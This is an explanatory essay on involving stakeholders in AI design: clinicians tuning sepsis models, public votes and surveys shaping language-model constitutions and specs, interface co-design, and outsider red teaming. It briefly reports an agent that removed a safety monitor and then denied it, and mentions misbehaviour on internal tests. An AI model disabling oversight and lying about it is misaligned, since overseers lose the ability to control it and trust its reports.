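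### Clinicians and sepsis models

Medical models often do have too many variables for that. Magana Arango and Shilton give few details of how clinicians' feedback changed the model in Project Sepsis. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account, from the builders' side, of the development of Sepsis Watch, a tool used in the emergency department of Duke University's hospital.

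The model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk estimate every hour. Clinicians can't see how it combines its inputs, but they specified and checked every type of data it uses. They also told the developers that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up rather than late detection, so much of the software tracks whether patients get the recommended treatment.

They also helped choose the threshold at which the tool marks a patient as high-risk. A low threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms, and calculation cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one extra case. After several rounds of reviewing patients' records, the team settled on a risk score of 60%. At that level, about one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

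Clinicians were comparing the new tool, which was wrong in four out of five alerts, with an earlier system that had shown some patients' doctors more than 100 pop-ups a day, 86% of which staff had cancelled. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the tool's introduction, reports that the clinical team chose specialist nurses to receive the new alerts because frontline staff were tired of alerts. A false alarm rate that is tolerable when a nurse screens each alert could be intolerable when the alerts are pop-ups. Clinicians can judge this only if developers tell them how many alerts to expect.

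Even an accurate model may be of little help if it flags the wrong patients. *Tempo* (2025), which presents software for data scientists and domain experts to specify predictive models together, describes two successive models at another hospital. The first mostly found patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating. The second, built to predict sepsis earlier, led to fewer changes in treatment, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and there was no agreed action to take. The developers suggested targeting patients whom clinicians tend to miss and who would benefit from early treatment. Asking clinicians what they would do after an alert might have revealed the second model's problem before anyone trained it.

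### Why tuning is not a test

Tuning a model with stakeholders can help them understand what the model optimises and help developers learn which trade-offs people accept, but it doesn't show how the model will perform on new data. Suppose clinicians review 40 known cases of sepsis and the model misses eight, so the developers adjust it until it misses only two. The clinicians have now seen it catch 95% of these cases, but the adjustments may suit only those 40 patients, and the model could still miss eight of the next 40 cases.

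The usual remedy is to keep some data out of the tuning. In the housing example, applicants and caseworkers could tune the model on one year's applications. The developers would then freeze the model, run it on the following year's applications, and show the same group the errors. If the group asks for more changes, the developers need another set of unused applications to test the revised model.

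The Sepsis Watch team ran two such tests, measuring how often the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without. It did so 88% of the time for patients they had held back from the original data, and 94% of the time for emergency patients from about three years later, compared with 50% for guessing. The second test is better evidence about future use, because a hospital's patients and practices change. But it doesn't show how well the model works in intensive care, and the information sheet for clinicians warns against using the model there without further evaluation.

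A test on new patients can also mislead if the data contain clues to what staff already suspect. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a widely used commercial model from the software company Epic identified 87% of high-risk patients. This fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect clinicians' suspicions. Stakeholders reviewing old cases together could easily miss this, because a complete record includes the tests that doctors ordered once they were worried.

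Clinicians' advice could add inputs that reflect what staff already suspect. At Virtua Health, a group of five hospitals in New Jersey, clinicians checked and added to the list of inputs for a new sepsis model. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (2023) reports that the model caught 92% of cases in held-back data and 91% after launch, with false-alarm rates of 7% and 6%. The hospitals' existing commercial model had a false-alarm rate of 30%. The new model was rightly tested again after launch, but its inputs included counts of antibiotics and the staff's own screening for signs of sepsis, so some of its accuracy may come from patients whom staff already suspected of having it.

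Finding out whether a model helps patients takes a different kind of study. TREWS, a sepsis tool that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, reduced deaths in a trial at several hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's advantage over Epic's model to this co-design. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, and no trial has compared TREWS with a version built without the nurses.

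## Tuning language models with public input

The sepsis and food-donation tools each had one job, and their builders could speak to many of the people involved. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no single community of users. The same model might help a tenant appeal against the city's housing decision and a landlord draft an eviction notice. In December 2025, Claude's maker, Anthropic, interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users, who came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, according to *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Even interviews on this scale leave out people who never use Claude but whom it writes about.

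A random sample of 1,000 adults is enough to estimate public opinion in a country of any size to within about three percentage points. But a group that makes up 2% of the population will have about 20 people in that sample, and the margin of error for that group is 22 points. A survey can also cover only a tiny fraction of the situations in which people use the model.

Participants also can't adjust a language model directly, whereas those at the food charity could set the weights themselves. A large language model has billions of weights, and none of them represents a value such as respect or caution. Developers therefore have to turn public input into written principles or preference data (people's choices between responses) that they can use in training. In both cases, someone has to interpret what the public meant.

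### Writing a constitution by vote

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model with a constitution, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model writes pairs of responses to prompts, and an AI judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle from the list. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those the judge picked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the separate choices of many crowdworkers.

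In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race, which the company couldn't track. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
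2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a modified version of the online platform Polis. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements.
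3. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and the researchers kept the statements that did well in both.
4. The researchers merged duplicates and reworded the statements as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became the principle quoted above.
5. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. Everything else about the training was the same.

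The third step used a score called group-aware consensus:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

One group was nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 80% support overall but scores only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% support in each group. This scoring method protects a minority much better than the majority votes that labelling projects often use.

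*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still calls the process a kind of majority rule, and the objection has some merit. The score protects only the groups the software finds. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.90 and pass.

The researchers also based the cut-off mainly on the length of Anthropic's constitution, rather than on how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 as well, because a list of similar length was more likely to work with the existing training method. If the company's document had been longer, they would have included less popular statements.

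### What the public's constitution changed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for disabled people. It also tended to describe what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what the model should avoid.

The two models did almost equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Another test used questions that didn't contain enough information for an answer, to see whether the models would fall back on stereotypes. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, especially disability.

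Human raters who talked to the models found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which means that raters would favour one model in about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The public's model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative, even though Americans had chosen its rules. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. People can want a chatbot to stay neutral on questions where they take sides themselves, so a model that follows the public's rules won't necessarily answer as the public would.

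The reduction in bias is good evidence that public input can improve a language model, because the two models differed only in their constitutions. But there was just one model of each kind, and Anthropic didn't write a second constitution of its own for comparison. A constitution with more about fairness and accessibility might have reduced bias equally well, whoever wrote it. Anthropic could have written one, but its constitution had no specific focus on accessibility until the public supplied it.

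The public's model was an experiment, not a product. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The exercise therefore affected a product, but Anthropic chose what to take from it.

### Discussing the rules first

Polis participants don't discuss the statements, and their votes don't show why they agree. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead had members of four historically under-represented groups in the United States discuss the outputs of language models, and drew norms from what they said.

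An objection is more useful to developers when they know the reason for it, because they can apply that reason to cases nobody raised. Discussion also gives people a chance to change their minds. But it is slow, the sample is small, and the results depend on the researchers' interpretation rather than a vote count. STELA elicited norms but did not train a model on them, so it provides no evidence about how such a model would behave.

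### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), though OpenAI did not consider the pilots broadly representative.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort that August. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the US, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the right response is debatable, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. They did not have to read the whole Spec.

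OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Where its rankings differed from people's, a researcher and an automated system each looked for patterns and proposed changes to the Spec. The researcher noticed some things the automated system missed, such as how participants wanted the model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI takes as a sign that they largely agree with the Spec. But the company acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement might therefore have appeared whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI could have tested this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one.

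OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, describes what happened to three of the proposals:

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, if it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
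| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has done more work on safeguards |

OpenAI's internal reviewers made these decisions by weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. Of the three proposals, they accepted the one that clarified an existing rule and held back the two that would have given users something new. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and it reported a change to the document but no measured change in a model.

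### Training on people's choices

Developers can also train a model on people's choices instead of written rules. A person sees two or more responses to a prompt and picks the best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses that people tend to pick. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

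chance that people prefer response A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a question about their weight, and 40% prefer a gentle one. The reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.4 higher. A language model trained only to maximize this score will give the blunt answer every time, even to the 40% who prefer the gentle one. Developers can limit how far training pushes the model, but a single score cannot record that the two groups want different things.

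Developers need to know which people prefer which responses. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, linked people's backgrounds and stated preferences to their ratings of live conversations with language models. It covered 1,500 people from 75 countries and 8,011 conversations with 21 models. This was a wide range of countries for the time, but an average of 20 people per country is too few to show what people in most countries prefer.

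*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger dataset called Community Alignment, with almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. The researchers had also surveyed representative samples from these countries, 15,000 people in total, and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If all the responses people compare express similar values, they can't show that they would have preferred something else, and recruiting more people doesn't help. The researchers therefore deliberately generated varied responses for people to compare.

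Similarly, three of the four responses to each prompt in OpenAI's survey were meant to cover different realistic opinions. OpenAI has published the rankings, so other developers can train on them or combine them by a different method.

Mushkani and colleagues list PRISM and Collective Constitutional AI as examples of participatory approaches. By the stricter definition of participation, the people in PRISM only supplied data, since they had no say in whether or how a developer would use their ratings. How a developer combines ratings can matter more than who gave them, as in the fine-tuning experiment with American and German raters.

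### What the companies did next

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that explaining the company's intentions makes the document work better in training. The new format also makes the earlier kind of vote harder to use, because a company can add a popular statement to a list fairly easily, but a document that argues for its conclusions needs authors who agree on the argument.

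Anthropic got comments on its values from people in different fields and traditions while writing the constitution. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes further discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training. The document doesn't describe any vote or other rule for combining the groups' views.

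One of these discussions did lead to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character talked about how a mentor can help someone resist pressure to act against their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, misbehaviour was markedly less common on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The idea came from people who knew something the developers didn't, and a vote on principles would probably never have produced it. The developers could also test it without asking whether the scholars represented anyone.

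The 81,000 interviews were about users' hopes and fears, so they weren't a vote on rules either. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the web page of the team that does this kind of research, states that the company uses the team's findings to change Claude's behaviour. This is too general to show interviewees whether their own concerns had any effect.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users can direct the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. On Arnstein's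 ladder this is consultation, because OpenAI hasn't promised to act on the answers.

| Exercise | How organisers combined the input | Measured change in a model | Who decided what to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes, with support needed in both opinion groups | Less social bias, similar ability | Researchers for the experiment, Anthropic for Claude |
| STELA | Researchers drew norms from discussions | None, as it trained no model | The researchers |
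| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Rankings, turned into proposed rules | None reported | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Left to whoever uses the data | Depends on the use | Whoever trains a model on them |
| Anthropic's 2026 dialogues | No rule described | Less misbehaviour with the reminder tool | Anthropic |

### Popular rules and trustworthy models

Letting the public choose a model's rules doesn't necessarily make the model more trustworthy. A popular rule can be unsafe or too vague to guide the model, and the trained model may not follow it.

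Many participants in OpenAI's survey wanted more tailored political content, which could be unsafe. A single request, such as for a leaflet aimed at young renters, seems harmless. The danger is that someone could generate a million different leaflets, each aimed at one voter's weaknesses. OpenAI was probably right to hold back on this proposal, and a binding vote might have made its model more popular but also more dangerous.

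But the survey doesn't show that people would still want this after hearing about the risk. As OpenAI acknowledges, participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. They were much like the mothers in Arnstein's example who asked for playgrounds. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked again to learn whether it disagreed with the public about values or only about facts.

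Vagueness is harder to avoid, because vague statements tend to win more agreement in a vote. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, partly because each person can decide what that means. A statement about what the model should tell a 15-year-old who asks about contraception would divide people and probably fall below the cut-off. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among the public's statements, but this may be partly because many of the statements were so general.

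Even clear principles can conflict. In the public's constitution, one principle is to choose the response that is easiest to understand, and another is to choose the one least likely to give information without high confidence that it is right. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the first principle favours a short answer and the second a careful one. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that these decisions need much more human input.

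Companies have the same difficulty when they write the rules themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. According to Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, there is little independent guidance on how to write such documents. Specific rules still seem worth writing. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, but specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

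A model may also fail to follow a rule that is safe and clear. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model obeyed the public's constitution. They found signs that it did. For example, it explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. But these examples came from prompts the researchers had chosen to bring out differences between the models.

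OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic admits much the same about Claude and its constitution. Constantin reports that a week before OpenAI rewrote the Spec, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Honesty is one of the Spec's five values and presumably one of the least controversial, so more public support for it would not have prevented the incident.

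Rules can also go out of date. Moderators of the 2023 vote removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent that can send email could report illegal activity, so the question now matters, but the 1,002 participants never got to decide it.

### Why ask the public at all?

These problems are reasons to test a model whoever chose its rules, but they don't show that experts alone should choose them. Engineers can estimate how many children would get past an age check, but they can't calculate how many would be acceptable in order to let adults read erotica. As with false alarms about sepsis, someone has to make a value judgement, and a company still makes one when it decides privately.

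Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. A fair procedure is one way to find them. People may accept a rule they voted against if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

None of the companies' exercises fully meets this standard, because in each one the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the more comprehensive a company's constitution is, the less room it leaves for democratic challenge. The article holds that legislatures, treaties and the public should settle questions such as whether AI may identify bombing targets. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*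 compares Anthropic's promises with those of Meta, which adopted a human rights policy in 2021 and later disappointed many of its users and employees.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of randomly selected citizens. Random selection would remove the company's control over who takes part, and a council that met for several weeks could hear about risks before it decided. Its decisions would still be binding only if a company agreed to that or a law required it.

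Such a council would be well suited to questions like how a chatbot should handle political arguments by default, where people disagree about values and can understand what is at stake. It would have no special ability to judge whether a safety filter works.

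## Designing interfaces and prompts

The people who design an interface decide which outputs users see, how certain those outputs look, who sees them, and what someone who disagrees can do. For example, a hospital could show the same risk score to every doctor as a pop-up or to one nurse as a coloured card, with a margin of error, a list of reasons, or neither.

In the housing example, a caseworker might see that an applicant ranks 212th out of 5,000. The rank looks exact even if the model can barely distinguish 212th from 400th. If accepting the rank takes one click and changing it takes a written paragraph, most caseworkers will accept it. The applicant has no screen and can object only if a letter mentions the ranking.

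An interface that makes it easy to disagree with an AI can still fail users if it offers help at the wrong stage of their work. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes an AI module that suggested a diagnosis of sepsis, which clinicians could accept, reject or dismiss. Experts considered it useless, or even an intimidating "competitor", because it offered an answer at the final stage of diagnosis and they needed help earlier.

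### How nurses shaped Sepsis Watch

Co-design usually starts with the work people already do. At Duke, the Sepsis Watch team gathered requirements before writing any code. The nurses who would use the tool moved around the hospital and were often interrupted by emergencies, so the display had to work on a tablet and make sense at a glance.

Prototypes come next. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, designers met the nurses repeatedly, and a planned dashboard of risk scores became a tool for managing the nurses' work. The first version let a nurse "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient from the screen for 12 hours. A later version removed this option and kept every patient visible in one of four lists.

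Each patient has a card, which is black if they already meet the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about every black or red card. A patient moves to the treatment list only if the doctor agrees, so a doctor can disagree just by saying so on the phone.

Sendak and colleagues deliberately left explanations of the scores off the cards, partly because the treatment is much the same whatever causes the sepsis, and partly because doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing how they work. Clinicians instead chose which facts about the patient should appear beside the risk level. They also helped design a one-page sheet, patterned on a drug label, with a warning that the model's scores come without explanations and instructions on when to stop using it.

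The last step before launch is to test on realistic cases. For three months the tool ran on live data as a trial, without nurses calling doctors. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, and the team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

Some problems appeared only once nurses were using the software. They were filling in a paper form alongside the tablet, so an update two months after launch added some of the form's functions to the software. The update allowed longer comments on any patient and marked treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given. Nurses also began reading a patient's full record before phoning, a use nobody had designed for.

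For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the emergency doctors who worked with the tool. Most emergency doctors never saw its screen. The nurses generally praised its accuracy, but the doctors trusted it less. One complained that the calls it prompted disrupted work and often added nothing. Another said that a call reliably came an hour after ordering blood cultures, so the alert reflected what the doctor already suspected. A doctor also recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

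The nurses viewed the tool more favourably than the doctors did, and participation is only one possible explanation. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the tool, compared with one of the seven doctors. But nurses could also choose when to look at the screen, while doctors were interrupted. The team had also given the nurses data on the programme's success, while several doctors were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed.

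### What changed for patients

*Sepsis Watch™*, a web page by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped lead the rollout, reports that the hospital's compliance with the recommended three-hour treatment during the pilot was double its average over the previous two years.

The claimed doubling can't apply to every measure of that treatment. From March to August 2018, before the launch that November, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics and two key tests within three hours, a rate too high to double. The claim presumably uses the official national measure, which hospitals calculate from a random sample of records and on which Duke had scored lower.

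Faster treatment also doesn't guarantee that more patients survive. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studied 117,510 patients and found no change in deaths or discharges to hospice when the official measure came in. A later review, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025), found 12 studies of whether complying with the measure reduces deaths. Five showed a significant benefit, but they had weaknesses such as not adjusting for other differences between patients.

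*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies and found that sepsis alerts in general were associated with lower mortality. Duke's claim about Sepsis Watch covers only treatment, and it can't isolate the effect of the interface because the hospital introduced the model, the nurses' calls, the training and an oversight committee together.

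### The kidney-transplant workshops

About 20% of the kidneys that American teams recover from dead donors go unused, some because nobody finds a willing transplant centre in time. *Designing explainable AI to improve human-AI team performance* (Subramanian, Canfield and Shank, 2024) describes nine months of interviews and workshops on how AI might help. The 39 participants were 16 staff of transplant centres, 15 staff of the organisations that recover and place organs, and 8 transplant recipients.

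The first sessions mapped the existing process and where AI might fit. In the second workshop, small groups discussed realistic kidney offers and made their own decisions before seeing a model's prediction. The researchers included cases where the model was wrong, which is worth copying because people who see only correct predictions never find out whether the screen would help them notice a bad one.

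The third workshop compared four displays, each adding something to the one before:

1. a prediction that the centre should accept or decline the kidney
2. how confident the model is
3. which factors raised or lowered the prediction
4. how sensitive the prediction is to each factor

Surgeons preferred the second display. The model's reasons mostly matched what surgeons already knew, so they wanted those reasons available only for hard cases. Recipients and the coordinators who place organs tended to prefer the fourth display. Coordinators sometimes have to justify departing from the official priority list, and detailed reasons would help.

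Only four people from transplant centres attended that third workshop, down from twelve at the previous stage, so the surgeons' preference came from very few surgeons. Two-hour workshops are hard for hospital staff to attend, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) instead proposes six sessions short enough for a lunch break. Participants would first judge what information would be useful, whether or not it is feasible, and later set minimum requirements for five scenarios in which AI plays a growing part in care.

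Some requests in the kidney workshops went beyond interface design. Coordinators wanted to know how long a kidney would take to reach each centre. They also needed predictions about particular surgeons, since some accept riskier kidneys than others. The national data don't identify surgeons, so an interface using those data couldn't show such predictions.

Getahun, Babaee and colleagues report in *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons’ Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases* that the project then built two models. One estimates how likely a candidate is to receive a transplant, and the other identifies kidneys that will be hard to place. These models fit what the two professional groups had asked for. Patients got less from the process because the 2024 paper left most of their feedback for later work.

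### Liking, understanding and relying

Researchers can measure whether people like an interface, understand its output, and follow that output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the others.

Most workshops record what people think of a design rather than how it affects them. *Understanding Perspectives of Patients, Caregivers and Clinicians towards Emerging Collaborative-decision Making Technologies* (2026) reports seven sessions in which 19 young kidney patients, caregivers and clinicians discussed mock-ups and imagined using them. Such sessions can reveal that a display is confusing or insulting, but people are poor judges of how a tool affects them. In one experiment that Subramanian and colleagues review, medical experts said that software that filled in labels for them made them more engaged, but it had made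 them less engaged.

Researchers can measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new case. People often become less sure that they understand the model after trying this.

The third measure, appropriate reliance, matters most for the people a decision affects. Suppose caseworkers use a model to decide whether each of 100 housing applications is urgent. The model is right about 80 and wrong about 20. These invented figures compare three screens that show the same predictions:

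| | Plain screen | Polished screen | Screen that flags unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers follow the model when it is right (out of 80) | 68 | 76 | 74 |
| Caseworkers override it when it is wrong (out of 20) | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Caseworkers follow it in total | 74 | 92 | 79 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 80 | 89 |

Caseworkers use the polished screen most, and would probably rate it highest in a satisfaction survey. But they make the fewest correct decisions with it, no more than the model would make alone, because they overtrust the model and have stopped catching its mistakes. They make the most correct decisions with the third screen because they know when to look more closely.

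Even these counts can overstate how much a tool helps, since a caseworker who agrees with correct advice might have made the same decision without it. To check, researchers can record people's decisions before and after showing them the advice, then count how many change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

Experiments on people working with AI give mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 87 comparisons of people working with and without AI, of which 76 were positive. But showing people reasons or uncertainty helped in some studies and did harm in others. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that people with AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone less often than expected.

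These reviews cover AI tools in general, regardless of who designed them. For Sepsis Watch, Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later, but they did not report how often staff followed or overrode wrong alerts.

The kidney project is running a randomised experiment in a simulator, where surgeons review past kidney offers and see an AI score before they decide, after a first decision, or not at all. Preliminary work suggests that showing the score afterwards leads to the best decisions, while showing it beforehand leads to the fastest. In July, an ASTS notice, *Participate in Study* (2026), was still inviting surgeons to join, and no results had appeared.

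In the experiment, researchers will judge surgeons partly by whether their decisions match those that real centres made. This is an awkward standard for a project meant to change those decisions, because a surgeon who accepts a good kidney that everyone refused would count as wrong. The researchers will also look at transplant outcomes, but these exist only for kidneys that somebody accepted. Because the experiment varies when surgeons see the score, it can't show whether a screen designed with surgeons works better than one designed without them.

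### Sharing the instructions

With a language model, much of the interface is text. Before a user types a prompt, the model has usually received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever deployed it. If the system prompt for the city's chatbot says never to give legal advice, the chatbot might refuse to tell an applicant the deadline for an appeal.

Magana Arango and Shilton noted that prompting is participatory in a sense, because users do it, but they found little organised work on how communities choose prompts. Since then, researchers have studied tools for sharing prompts. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes PromptHive, in which teachers write prompts that generate hints for classroom assignments, then post the prompts to a library where others can build on them. Using PromptHive helped the teachers write more effective and creative prompts. In another study,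 pairs of people wrote image prompts together, which made them discuss their ideas more.

Other tools give control to individual users. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers created 54 AI assistants, choosing each one's role and when it should interrupt. Choosing these settings makes a tool more convenient, but it doesn't give users a say in the instructions the tool follows for everyone else.

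Developers and the organisations that deploy models still write most system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) found that these prompts reflect the views of few other people, and suggests "prompt cards" that explain what the instructions are, why they exist and whom they serve. A card would inform users but wouldn't by itself let them change the instructions.

The city could also let applicants and caseworkers read the draft instructions beside the chatbot's answers to 20 real questions, reword the instructions, and see new answers within minutes. This is much easier than helping to retrain a model, and it shows participants how wording affects outputs. The city should then try the final version on questions the group hasn't seen, since an instruction that fixes the answer about appeals might lead to overconfident answers about immigration law. It should also record who can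 change the instructions later, because an official could easily delete the group's work.

### When a better screen sells the same model

One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that people who encounter a bad interface conclude that the technology is bad. People probably also conclude from a good interface that the technology is good, and this is the main danger of involving users in interface design. Users can help make a tool clearer and more pleasant, which leads their colleagues to accept it, without making its predictions any better.

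Some advice on winning trust has little to do with accuracy. *Reducing Kidney Discard With Artificial Intelligence Decision Support* observes that "trustworthy models tend to use anthropomorphism", meaning human-like features, or let users make small changes after an error. Human-like features can lead people to trust a model without making it more trustworthy.

The Sepsis Watch team also worked hard to get staff to accept the system. In presentations, the team called it a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence", and it relied on respected clinicians to promote the system. The team learned that individual patients' stories mattered more to frontline staff than statistics. But any model that flags enough patients will catch somebody early, so even a bad model can produce success stories. To its credit, the team presented failures as well as successes, and discussed switching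 the system off if it missed its targets.

Better presentation of a model's output can help patients even when the model stays the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the second version of Epic's sepsis model raised many false alarms across four American health systems, and recommended ways to silence some alerts. Doctors may pay more attention to alerts if a nurse screens out the false alarms first, but software that hides alerts until staff stop complaining may hide real cases too.

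A hospital or city can test whether a new screen makes a model's bad advice more persuasive by keeping the model fixed and giving staff past cases on both the old and new screens, including many where the model was wrong. If staff follow the bad advice more often on the new screen, the designers need to change the screen before anyone uses it on real people.

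## Auditing and red teaming with outsiders

A housing chatbot with a clear screen and well-worded instructions can still give one applicant in fifty the wrong deadline for an appeal. To find such errors, someone has to use the working system and check its answers. Developers do this, but they mostly try questions they already had in mind, and they may not recognise a wrong answer about circumstances unlike their own.

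For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues held 26 interviews and observed three public events. They found that most red teaming of generative AI follows four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the system and test later ones. These steps leave open who the testers are, who decides that an output is a failure, and whether anyone must fix it, and the main forms of outside testing differ on all three.

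| Form | Who tests | Who judges a finding | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public red-teaming event | Anyone who attends or enrols | The organisers or a panel | Usually nobody, as companies take part voluntarily |
| Audit by ordinary users | People who use the system or receive its decisions | The users, from their own experience | Whoever runs the system, if users have enough influence |
| Community toolkit | Advocates, who ask questions instead of running tests | The advocates | Nobody, until officials agree to respond |
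| Structured red teaming | People chosen for their knowledge of a group, language or topic | Trained annotators with a written guide | Developers, if they agreed to when they joined |

### DEF CON 2023

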